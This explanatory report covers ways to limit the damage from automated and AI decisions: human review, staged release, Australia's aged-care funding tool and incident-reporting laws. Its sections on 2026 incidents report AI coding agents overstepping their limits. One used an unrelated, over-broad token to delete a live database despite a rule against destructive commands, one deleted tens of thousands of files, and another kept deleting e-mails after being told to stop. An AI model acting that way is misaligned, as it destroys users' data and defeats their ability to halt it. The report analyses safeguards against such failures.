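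If reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer, the answer can't influence that judgment, and any disagreement is visible. Suppose the lender's reviewers decide 1,000 applications this way and get 5% of them wrong, independently of the software's errors. They would disagree with the software on 19 of its 20 errors and on 49 of its right decisions. If a second reviewer settles these 68 disagreements and is right 90% of the time, about 8 errors remain instead of 20. But at $25 a review, the lender would spend $26,700 to avoid about $6,000 in losses. On the 500 applications where the software has a 19% error rate, the same procedure would cost about $15,000 and avoid almost $40,000 in losses, if reviewers were as accurate on those harder cases.

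People can still give up a right answer after committing to it. In the experiment described earlier, where people chose an answer before seeing the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was wrong.

Limiting close review to selected cases has better support. A Swedish trial with 105,934 women used AI to score mammograms from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, while the comparison group had the standard two readers for every scan. Doctors found cancers between screenings, including some the readers had missed, in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). The trial established that the AI-supported method was no worse, which is a weaker result than the 12% reduction in the headline. The method also found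 29% more cancers at screening and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

A warning can also direct a reviewer's attention within a case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is useful, but the other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. Models often make the same mistakes, and in those cases the light might well be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

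Planted errors are more useful for measuring reviewers. An operator can count the errors that its reviewers catch, but not the ones they miss. If the lender slips 100 decisions it knows are wrong into a reviewer's queue and the reviewer catches 50, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 40% and 60%. The lender can estimate how often reviewers overturn correct decisions by having an expert re-examine a sample of the decisions they overturned. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the emissions experiment, a test made of misspelled numbers would have given a catch rate of 82%, and a test made of errors about the reporting rules would have given 31%.

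None of this helps if staff have no power to change the result, as with an aged-care tool that assessors could not override.

### Automated and advised decisions in UK law

People's legal rights over a decision also depend on whether a human took part in making it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has covered significant decisions based on personal data and made solely by automated processing. People affected by such a decision have the right to receive information about it, make their case, have a person intervene and contest the result.

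These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if an AI recommendation strongly influenced the outcome. An organisation can therefore reduce its legal duties by adding a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful, whether or not the reviewer catches any errors. This gives Green's objection some legal support, since review could weaken the safeguards for the people it is meant to protect.

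Public authorities still have a duty to inform themselves properly. The duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. The education secretary had ordered the local council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for them in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could make a reasonable selection without the teachers' help. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

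Huq argues that this duty should extend to AI, so that when an official relies heavily on a recommendation, reasonable inquiry would cover whether the system is suitable and reliable as well as the facts of the case. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether the courts' usual test is strict enough for such decisions. Under that test, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough information. Huq thinks the test is strict enough, because when an authority depends on a system, evidence of the system's reliability may be essential to a rational decision.

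Someone refused by software alone can ask for a person to look at the case, but someone refused by an official who always follows the software has to argue that the official's involvement wasn't meaningful, or persuade a court that the authority's inquiries were irrational. The lender's applicants can't use the second argument, because the Tameside duty applies to public bodies and not to private companies.

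## How is the damage limited once a wrong decision takes effect?

Some wrong decisions get past both the automatic checks and the reviewers. The damage they do then depends on how fast the system repeats them, how long it takes someone to stop it, and how much the operator can reverse:

damage = speed × time × loss per action − what can be undone

Speed here is the number of wrong actions that take effect per second or per day. When the lender's error rate jumps to 5%, it makes 125 wrong decisions a day at $500 each, which cost $1.875 million over 30 days. If the lender then wins back $300,000 of business from people it wrongly refused, the damage is $1.575 million. This formula gives the total cost of one incident, from the first wrong action to the last, rather than the average cost per decision that the expected-loss formula gives.

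### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop this function once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician didn't install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody double-checked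 the installation.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new type of order correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which had no working counter, and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. (The often-quoted $440 million is a little too low.)

Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit.

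By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. At the average rate, the total would have passed $2 million within a second. If losses grew in proportion to the position, an automatic stop at $2 million would have limited them to about $140,000.

The staff made things worse when they tried to repair the system. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those servers began to run the old function too. Similarly, restoring an agent's earlier state often fails because that state may contain the fault.

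Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013). Ten months before the incident, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems used test data to make real offers. Knight corrected that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders.

### The 98% figure

Srivastava and Sah use this incident to illustrate their formula, and conclude that Knight's software release had a 98% chance of going wrong. They reach that figure by putting the loss into the formula:

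$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

The 0.9 is their score for how automated the router was, and $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost. Solving for P(F) gives 0.98.

However, the left side of the formula should be an expected loss, which is an average over all releases, including those that went well. Srivastava and Sah used the loss from one release that went badly. If Knight had released new code 1,000 times and lost money only once, the average loss would be $440,000 per release, and the same calculation would give a failure chance of 0.1%. Without knowing the number of releases, one can't tell from the incident whether the failure chance was 0.1% or 98%.

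The other inputs are also doubtful. Using the SEC's figure of $460 million for the loss gives a P(F) of 102%, which is impossible. The calculation treats 0.9 as the probability that an error does harm, but 0.9 is a point on a scale of automation.

Treating the incident as a sample doesn't support the figure. One failure in one release is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate above 2.5%. Even that range assumes that someone picked the release without knowing its outcome, but Knight became a case study because its release failed. Srivastava and Sah themselves write that calculating a rate requires knowing how many deployments the incidents came from.

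They also estimate that closer oversight, with an automatic halt within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss by 83%. This figure comes from their assumption that oversight would reduce the chance of an error doing harm from 90% to 15%, and doesn't depend on the 98%. The damage formula gives a similar result with fewer assumptions. If losses had built up at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes instead of 45 would have reduced the loss to a ninth, or about $51 million.

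### Two deletions in 2026

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The deletion took 9 seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found a token, a key that lets a program give commands to an online service, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data.

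About 30 hours later, Crane wrote that the backups in the same volume were also gone and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway then recovered the data from the deleted volume, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

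Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the token's broad access and the lack of any undo for commands sent that way. It also corrects Crane on the backups, explaining that Railway kept separate copies at another site and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane is the only source for the 9 seconds, the instructions the agent had received and its written admission that it had broken them all. Even if genuine, the admission is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation.

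There is less evidence for the second case, from September. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the agent had finished ten of eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. The last job was to rebuild a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the computer, in this case to the developer's live files. The agent's clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there.

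The script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed most of the project's local history in Git, a program that records earlier versions of files. A list of 7,221 file names survived, but not the files' contents.

Every report of this case traces back to the developer's post, which has since disappeared from Reddit. The figure of 103 seconds comes from logs that the developer published, according to Volny.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report. The accounts differ on what was wrong with the script. Volny.cz reports that it guarded against symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but not against junctions. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a script that protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them.

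A user's first explanation can be wrong. In a case discussed on Hacker News, a developer blamed Claude Code for lost work but later found that their own tool had caused the loss by repeatedly resetting the folder. The September account is detailed and plausible, but nobody else has confirmed it.

| | Knight Capital | PocketOS | Developer's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | over 4 million trades | 1 deletion | 48,218 deletions |
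| Time | 45 minutes | 9 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Average speed | 1,500 a second | a single action | 470 a second |
| Result | over $460 million lost | about three days without the data | files and local history lost |

### Why a person is too slow

If someone needed five minutes to notice a problem, understand it and stop the system, the loss at Knight's average rate would be $51 million. Both deletions would have finished minutes before that. Even a developer who reacted within 60 seconds would have lost about 28,000 of the 48,218 files.

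Even after people notice an error, finding its source and deciding how to respond can take time. Knight's senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources and the monitoring tool lagged on busy days. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

An agent may also ignore an order to stop. TechRadar reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it worked well. When Yue let it work on a real inbox, it began to delete and archive hundreds of e-mails and continued after Yue told it to stop. A reliable way to stop an agent has to work without its cooperation, for example by cutting off its access.

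People can still make the important choices, but only in advance, by deciding what the system may do and when it must halt.

### Permissions and caps

The simplest way to limit damage is to make the damaging action impossible. If PocketOS's token could only have changed web addresses, the agent couldn't have deleted anything with it. Abdelwahab points out that Railway already offered tokens that restrict which projects a program can reach, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Crane wants tokens that also restrict what a program can do within a project, since a token for managing live web addresses might otherwise still let a program delete the live database.

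Written instructions are no substitute for limits enforced by the operating system. According to Crane, the agent had a rule against destructive commands and broke it. In the September case, an operating system that let the agent change only the test folder would have refused to delete files elsewhere, provided it checked each file's actual location. Checking folder names alone would have failed, because the junctions made the live files appear to be inside the test copy.

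Narrow permissions slow work down, because someone has to decide what access each task needs, and an agent without the right access stops and waits. Operators are therefore tempted to grant broad access once and forget about it.

A cap limits how much a system can do with the access it has. If the clean-up script had been capped at 8,000 deletions, slightly more than the number of files in the old copy, it could have destroyed at most 8,000 live ones. For Knight's router, the SEC suggests comparing the orders going out with those coming in, which would have exposed a program that turned 212 orders into millions.

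A tight cap sometimes blocks legitimate work. Suppose the lender approves an average of 6,000 loans a day, with a standard deviation of 300, and the daily numbers follow a bell curve. A cap of 6,600 would interrupt about eight normal days a year. A cap of 7,000 would interrupt one about every six years, but it would let through 400 more loans on a day when the software wrongly approved everyone. If none of those 400 borrowers repaid, the lender would lose another $840,000.

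A cap on the number of approvals doesn't reveal a slow decline in accuracy. If a lender's error rate rises from 2% to 5% while the number of approvals stays the same, the cap isn't reached, and the lender has to rely on monitoring the error rate.

### Halts and approvals

An automatic halt stops the system when a measurement passes a set limit. Knight Capital had one for some of one trading group's strategies, but none for its order router. A halt needs a signal that doesn't depend on the faulty part. One part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

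False halts cost money too, though often less than a runaway system. In the earlier example, a corrupted data feed cost the lender $1.25 million in one day. A halt after a tenth of that day would save $1.125 million. If each false halt costs $20,000 in lost business, the lender could afford 56 false halts for every such day it cuts short. Halting is harder to justify where stopping is dangerous or leaves a job half done. The operator also needs a plan for what happens next. Knight improvised its repair and spread the fault to seven more servers.

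The operator can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can reverse. The person has to give that approval through a channel the agent can't use, because an agent could type "yes" into an ordinary confirmation box itself. Requests also have to be rare, because a person can think properly about two a day but will probably just approve 200 quickly.

Requiring approval might not have helped in September. The agent was clearing out what it treated as an old test copy, and the developer would probably have agreed if asked. To be useful, the request would have needed to show the action's effect, for instance through a trial run listing 55,550 files when the copy held only 7,332.

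### Undo and backups

An operator can also make actions reversible. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups, which means storing deleted data for two more days.

A delay like this helps only if someone notices the error in time, as Crane did within minutes. In the lender's case, the fastest method considered earlier took 11 days to detect a jump in the error rate after 100 good days, so a 48-hour delay would have ended long before the alarm.

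Backups last longer, but they have to be somewhere the faulty system can't reach. PocketOS's backups and the September developer's Git history were both stored alongside the data they were meant to protect. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a local Git repository from an independent backup. The developer admitted not using GitHub, an online service that would have kept a copy elsewhere. Even a separate backup lacks any changes made since the last copy. Daily copies limit that loss to a day's work, but PocketOS briefly faced losing three months of bookings.

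Backups restore only data, so they can't cancel a stock trade, recall a prescription that a patient has already used, or recover money from a borrower who has spent it.

### Staged release

An operator can also limit damage by using new software on only a small share of cases at first. Suppose the lender has a new version of its software that gets 5% of decisions wrong instead of 2%. The lender needs to check about 1,000 decisions to detect the increase. If it uses the new version for everyone and checks 200 decisions a day, it finds out after five days and loses an extra $187,500. If it gives the new version 100 applications a day and checks them all, it finds out after ten days but loses only an extra $3,750.

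A slow rollout costs money when the new version is better. If the new version had an error rate of 1%, it would save the lender $12,500 a day when used on all applications, so limiting it to 1% of them for ten days would forgo about $124,000 in savings.

The early stages of a rollout also have to put the new system to real use. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the trading programme it was for didn't start until 1 August, so the eighth server got its first real test when the market opened that day.

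Utah is trying a staged release with patients. Since 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health has let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults there without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

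The pilot also limits the harm from each error. The system can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The system refers patients to a physician when its confidence is too low, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. The company must report any harmful reaction to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

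Accounts of the last stage differ. KDXU, a local radio station, describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. The interval between checks determines the time in the damage formula. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, a fault that appeared just after a check could affect about 230 prescriptions before the next weekly check, or 1,000 before the next monthly one.

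### What a run without errors proves

Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the true rate could still be nearly 3%. By the same 5% criterion, the upper limit after 500 cases with no errors is about 0.6%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

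| Cases without an error | True error rate could still be (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, no reported errors in 100 cases is consistent with a true rate of almost 6%. The limits also apply to the average patient. If the first 100 patients were spread evenly over the eight medicines, each medicine would have only 12 or 13 cases, and no reported errors for one of them would be consistent with an error rate of around 22%. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, avoids this problem by requiring a physician to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

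A perfect record is unlikely anyway. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's own tests. If they disagreed in 4% of cases, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients would be less than 2%. Some disagreements won't be errors, because two doctors may reasonably choose different creams. If four of the first 100 prescriptions were wrong, the true error rate could be between about 1% and 10%.

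Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A test that large can measure an error rate far more precisely than a test of 100 patients, but only for cases like those it included. The live stages check whether decisions are equally good for real patients, who submit their own photographs and answer questions about their medical history.

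The reported stages end after a set number of patients, not when the error rate falls below a set level. Reaching that number shows only that the system has been in use for a while. A rule based on results would set beforehand the number and severity of errors in the first 100 cases that would keep physicians checking every prescription. Two other companies in Utah's programme, which offer prescription refills and pelvic-floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay.

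## How do people outside the operator discover errors?

Monitoring, human review and staged release all rely on the operator to look for errors and act on them. When the operator doesn't, an applicant, auditor, court, journalist or researcher may find the errors instead. Each sees only some of the decisions, and seldom a representative sample. Australia's automated system for allocating home care has faced a year of complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate inquiry. These have revealed a lot about how the government ran the system, but nobody yet knows how often it is wrong.

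### How the Australian tool sets a funding level

About 1.1 million older Australians use government-funded home support, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much support new applicants to the main programme get. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm turns them into a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and adjacent levels differ by between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* (reprinted from The Conversation).

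The legal criteria (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) combine two scores with a yes-or-no condition. The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48 and is higher for people who can do more for themselves. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36 and is higher for people who already get more of the help they need. The condition is whether the person has "significant compounding factors", which depends on answers about matters such as memory, frailty, incontinence and the person's carer.

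| Functional independence | Needs met | Level without significant compounding factors | Level with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–41 | 0–30 | basic programme | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

Anyone more independent than this goes into the basic programme. Because of the boundaries, a small difference in the answers can be very expensive. For example, someone with a needs met score of 20 and no significant compounding factors gets level 4 with a functional independence score of 25, but level 7 with a score of 24. That one point is worth at least A$15,900 a year.

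A family that knows both scores can look up the row in the table, but can't work out which of the last two columns applies. An official explained why in an October 2025 email, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The legal rules set out the two scores, but not the regression equations (formulas fitted to past assessments) that determine whether compounding factors are significant. The official also wrote that the algorithm was not a black box because independent experts could examine it, but they could do so only if the department showed them the equations.

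The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final draft of the new aged care rules* (2025) ranks people in the queue by points. An urgent need for care is worth two points. Living alone, cognitive impairment, being Aboriginal or a Torres Strait Islander, being homeless or at risk of it, and waiting more than six months in a remote area are worth one point each. Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, and two or three make it medium priority. Under the draft, a person who needs care urgently but lives with a spouse and meets none of the other conditions would be medium priority. Rules like these may explain some of the complaints. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a woman with a progressive neurological illness who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs.

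### How assessors lost the power to override it

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors a way to override the tool's result. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect, the department issued a manual that limited overrides to short-term programmes and residential care. An assessor who thought someone at level 3 needed level 4 could no longer make the change. The department told assessment organisations that the criteria in the rules left no room for a different level, and that it would monitor how often assessors used the override.

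The ban on overrides had a reasonable aim, which was to share limited funding so that people with similar needs get similar amounts wherever they live and whoever assesses them. A ban also has some statistical support, because reviewers can introduce more errors than they remove when a system is nearly always right. But that argument depends on the error rate, which the department didn't know. In its prepared answers for assessors, the department responded to the question of how anyone would know that the algorithm gave the correct outcome by saying that it had built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments.

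Those assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, mainly to judge whether the department could use them to build a classification that would run alongside funding decisions. It advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. The review's scope did not include whether the system would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also noted that assessors had seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, although cognition is one of the compounding factors.

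The trial also couldn't show whether the levels were right. According to The Conversation's article, the best method would be to record what care people received at each level of need and whether they did well on it. Nobody has published evidence of such a test. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. Liao reports that officials told a Senate hearing the algorithm itself had no trial before its launch. The trial the department refers to tested the questions and collected the answers.

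Assessors meet the person, so they have information that the algorithm lacks, like the social workers who did well with a risk score in the child-protection trial. They might also be too generous to people they meet, and a trial with overrides would have shown whether they are.

### Why 59% is not the error rate

By early June 2026, people had requested 989 reviews of the tool's decisions, about ten times as many per month as under the old system, which had 170 requests in all of 2024–25. Liao reports that the department had finalised 606 of the 989. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. The remaining 65 are unexplained. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on.

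This doesn't mean that the tool gets 59% of its decisions wrong, or even 10%, because only some people appeal. Suppose a tool makes 100,000 decisions, and reviewers always judge correctly:

| Decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions appealed | Right decisions appealed | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 200 | 139 | 59% |
| 20,000 (20%) | 200 | 139 | 59% |

In the top row, one in five people with a wrong decision appeals, and in the bottom row one in a hundred does. The tool in the bottom row makes 20 times as many errors, but the appeal results are identical. The department can't tell the tools apart unless it knows how many people with wrong decisions don't appeal. Many probably don't, because applicants are old and often ill, have 28 days to ask for a review, and may not know how the tool reached its result.

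Appeals also reveal only errors that set the level too low, since nobody has a reason to challenge a level that is too high. The lender has the opposite problem, because its repayment records reveal wrong approvals but never wrong refusals.

Even the 224 rulings are hard to interpret. A reviewer may change a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer or because the person's health has got worse, and neither would be an error in the algorithm. An affirmed decision may still be a bad one. The criteria are part of the law, so reviewers presumably have to apply the same table. They can correct an entry, but they can't give more money to someone whose entries are accurate but whose level is too low.

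A random sample would give a much better estimate of how often the levels are wrong. If independent clinicians reassessed 400 people chosen at random and judged 10% of the levels to be wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. Because clinicians disagree with one another, at least two would have to assess each person. The department would find levels that are too high as well as too low, including those of people who never complain.

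### What the Ombudsman found

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating complaints about an aged care tool, but not the algorithm itself. Critics thought this distinction bordered on the absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry limited to complaints could miss the central problem.

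In the report of 26 October, Anderson went further and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information didn't adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and Anderson said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The department had cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, but the trial and the consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life reports that Anderson also concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them.

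The ombudsman also found that the department had not made assessment companies meet the quality checks in their contracts or verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's report. Assessors enter the answers the algorithm uses, so a wrong answer will lead to a wrong level.

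The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how often people got wrong results. Anderson judged that many of the outcomes people had raised were inappropriate, but these were contested cases, so the judgment has the same selection problem as the appeals.

One of Anderson's ten recommendations is a law that would let officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases, in which assessors can change what goes into the system but the algorithm still decides the funding. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year. In March the aged care minister,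 Sam Rae, said the system was "doing a good job", but ministers now accept that it "isn't always getting it right". *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee also called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the tool.

### Robodebt

Critics often compare the tool with Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme took annual income from tax records and, if the person didn't supply payslips, spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. The scheme would count A$650 of income in every fortnight, and the government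 would demand some of the benefits back. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way.

The error was simple, and people outside the government noticed it early. Complaints, campaigns and press reports multiplied from the end of 2016. In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. But that level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, and the government continued the practice without appealing against them. In an early test case, it cancelled the debt before the court could rule. It did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. A royal commission set out the full history in 2023.

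The appeals revealed the error only to the operator, which carried on. Anderson found in 2026 that the health department had not complied with two of the royal commission's recommendations. One was to give people a way to seek review, explain decisions in plain language, and make the rules and algorithms public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

Robodebt's calculation had no basis in law, so a court could end it. The aged-care criteria, however, are law, so a court could find that every decision followed them without deciding whether they give people enough care.

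### What each channel can and can't reveal

Complaints and appeals cost little and come from the people with the strongest reason to notice errors. They work badly when each person sees only one case, which might be bad luck. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that an IT error in another Australian system automatically cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024. That is about 35 people a month across the country, and none of them could have seen the pattern from their own case. Someone has to put the cases together, and Anderson criticised the health department for making too little use of complaints to find faults.

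People also have to know that software was involved. The Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 government agencies and found that only four (17%) disclosed automated decision-making. A person refused by one of the others may reasonably assume that an official considered their case.

Independent validation is the only one of these channels that can measure an error rate, because researchers can test cases that nobody complained about. The studies of Epic's sepsis model did this with hospital records. Validation requires access to the system's decisions and a reliable way to tell which were right. The health department published information about its funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. If they can, they will be able to check whether the software follows its equations. They will still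 need evidence about people's care to judge the equations themselves.

Auditors can demand records that applicants never see. An applicant can't know that the department failed to check an assessor's qualifications, so nobody would have complained. But auditors mostly compare what an agency does with its rules and contracts, and they examine only a limited number of subjects. *Aged care single assessment system*, an Australian National Audit Office page on a possible audit, describes the assessment system.

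Journalists find the cases that make good stories, usually those with a large loss and a victim willing to talk. The public learned about the deleted PocketOS database that way, from the founder's own account. An error that gave a thousand people each slightly too little home care would be much harder to report on. Freedom of information requests can reveal how a decision came about, as they did with the override, although the department blacked out much of the correspondence it released.

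Court cases and enforcement can force an organisation to explain itself under oath, and the SEC's order against Knight Capital is still the best account of that company's failure. But they are slow, and someone must have suffered a loss large enough to justify the cost. An operator can also settle with the few people who sue, as the Australian government did by cancelling a debt, while the error continues for everyone else.

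### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI in public databases, mostly from the news. These are useful for learning what can go wrong. They can't show how often it goes wrong, because they count failures without counting the decisions from which the failures came. The number of reports is roughly

reports = decisions × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those reported

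The lender makes 3.65 million decisions a year with a 2% error rate, so 73,000 are wrong. If people notice one error in 100 and report one in ten of those, the database receives 73 reports. A rival with the same error rate makes only 36,500 decisions a year, 730 of them wrong, but its customers notice half of the errors and report every one they notice. The database receives 365 reports about the rival, five times as many as about the lender. Comparisons over time have the same problem. If reports double in a year, the systems may have got worse, companies may be using them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested.

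Appeal counts are more useful when the number of decisions is also published. For Australian aged care, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) gives the number of completed assessments each quarter, so an outsider can calculate how many people appeal per 1,000 assessments and whether that rate is rising. The share of errors that go unnoticed remains unknown and can only be estimated by checking a sample of decisions.

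### Which decisions the reporting laws miss

Newer laws require some companies to report incidents, so outsiders don't have to wait for a victim or a journalist to reveal them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a stolen or uncontrolled model that injures someone, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

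Both laws are about rare and extreme events. A lender that builds its own scoring model is not a frontier developer, and even thousands of wrong refusals are not a critical safety incident. For the same reasons, neither law would cover the Australian tool if it were in California or New York. California also keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, so an applicant couldn't use them to find out about a particular system.

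The EU's AI Act covers more everyday decisions. Its high-risk category includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a credit model could qualify even if no one is injured.

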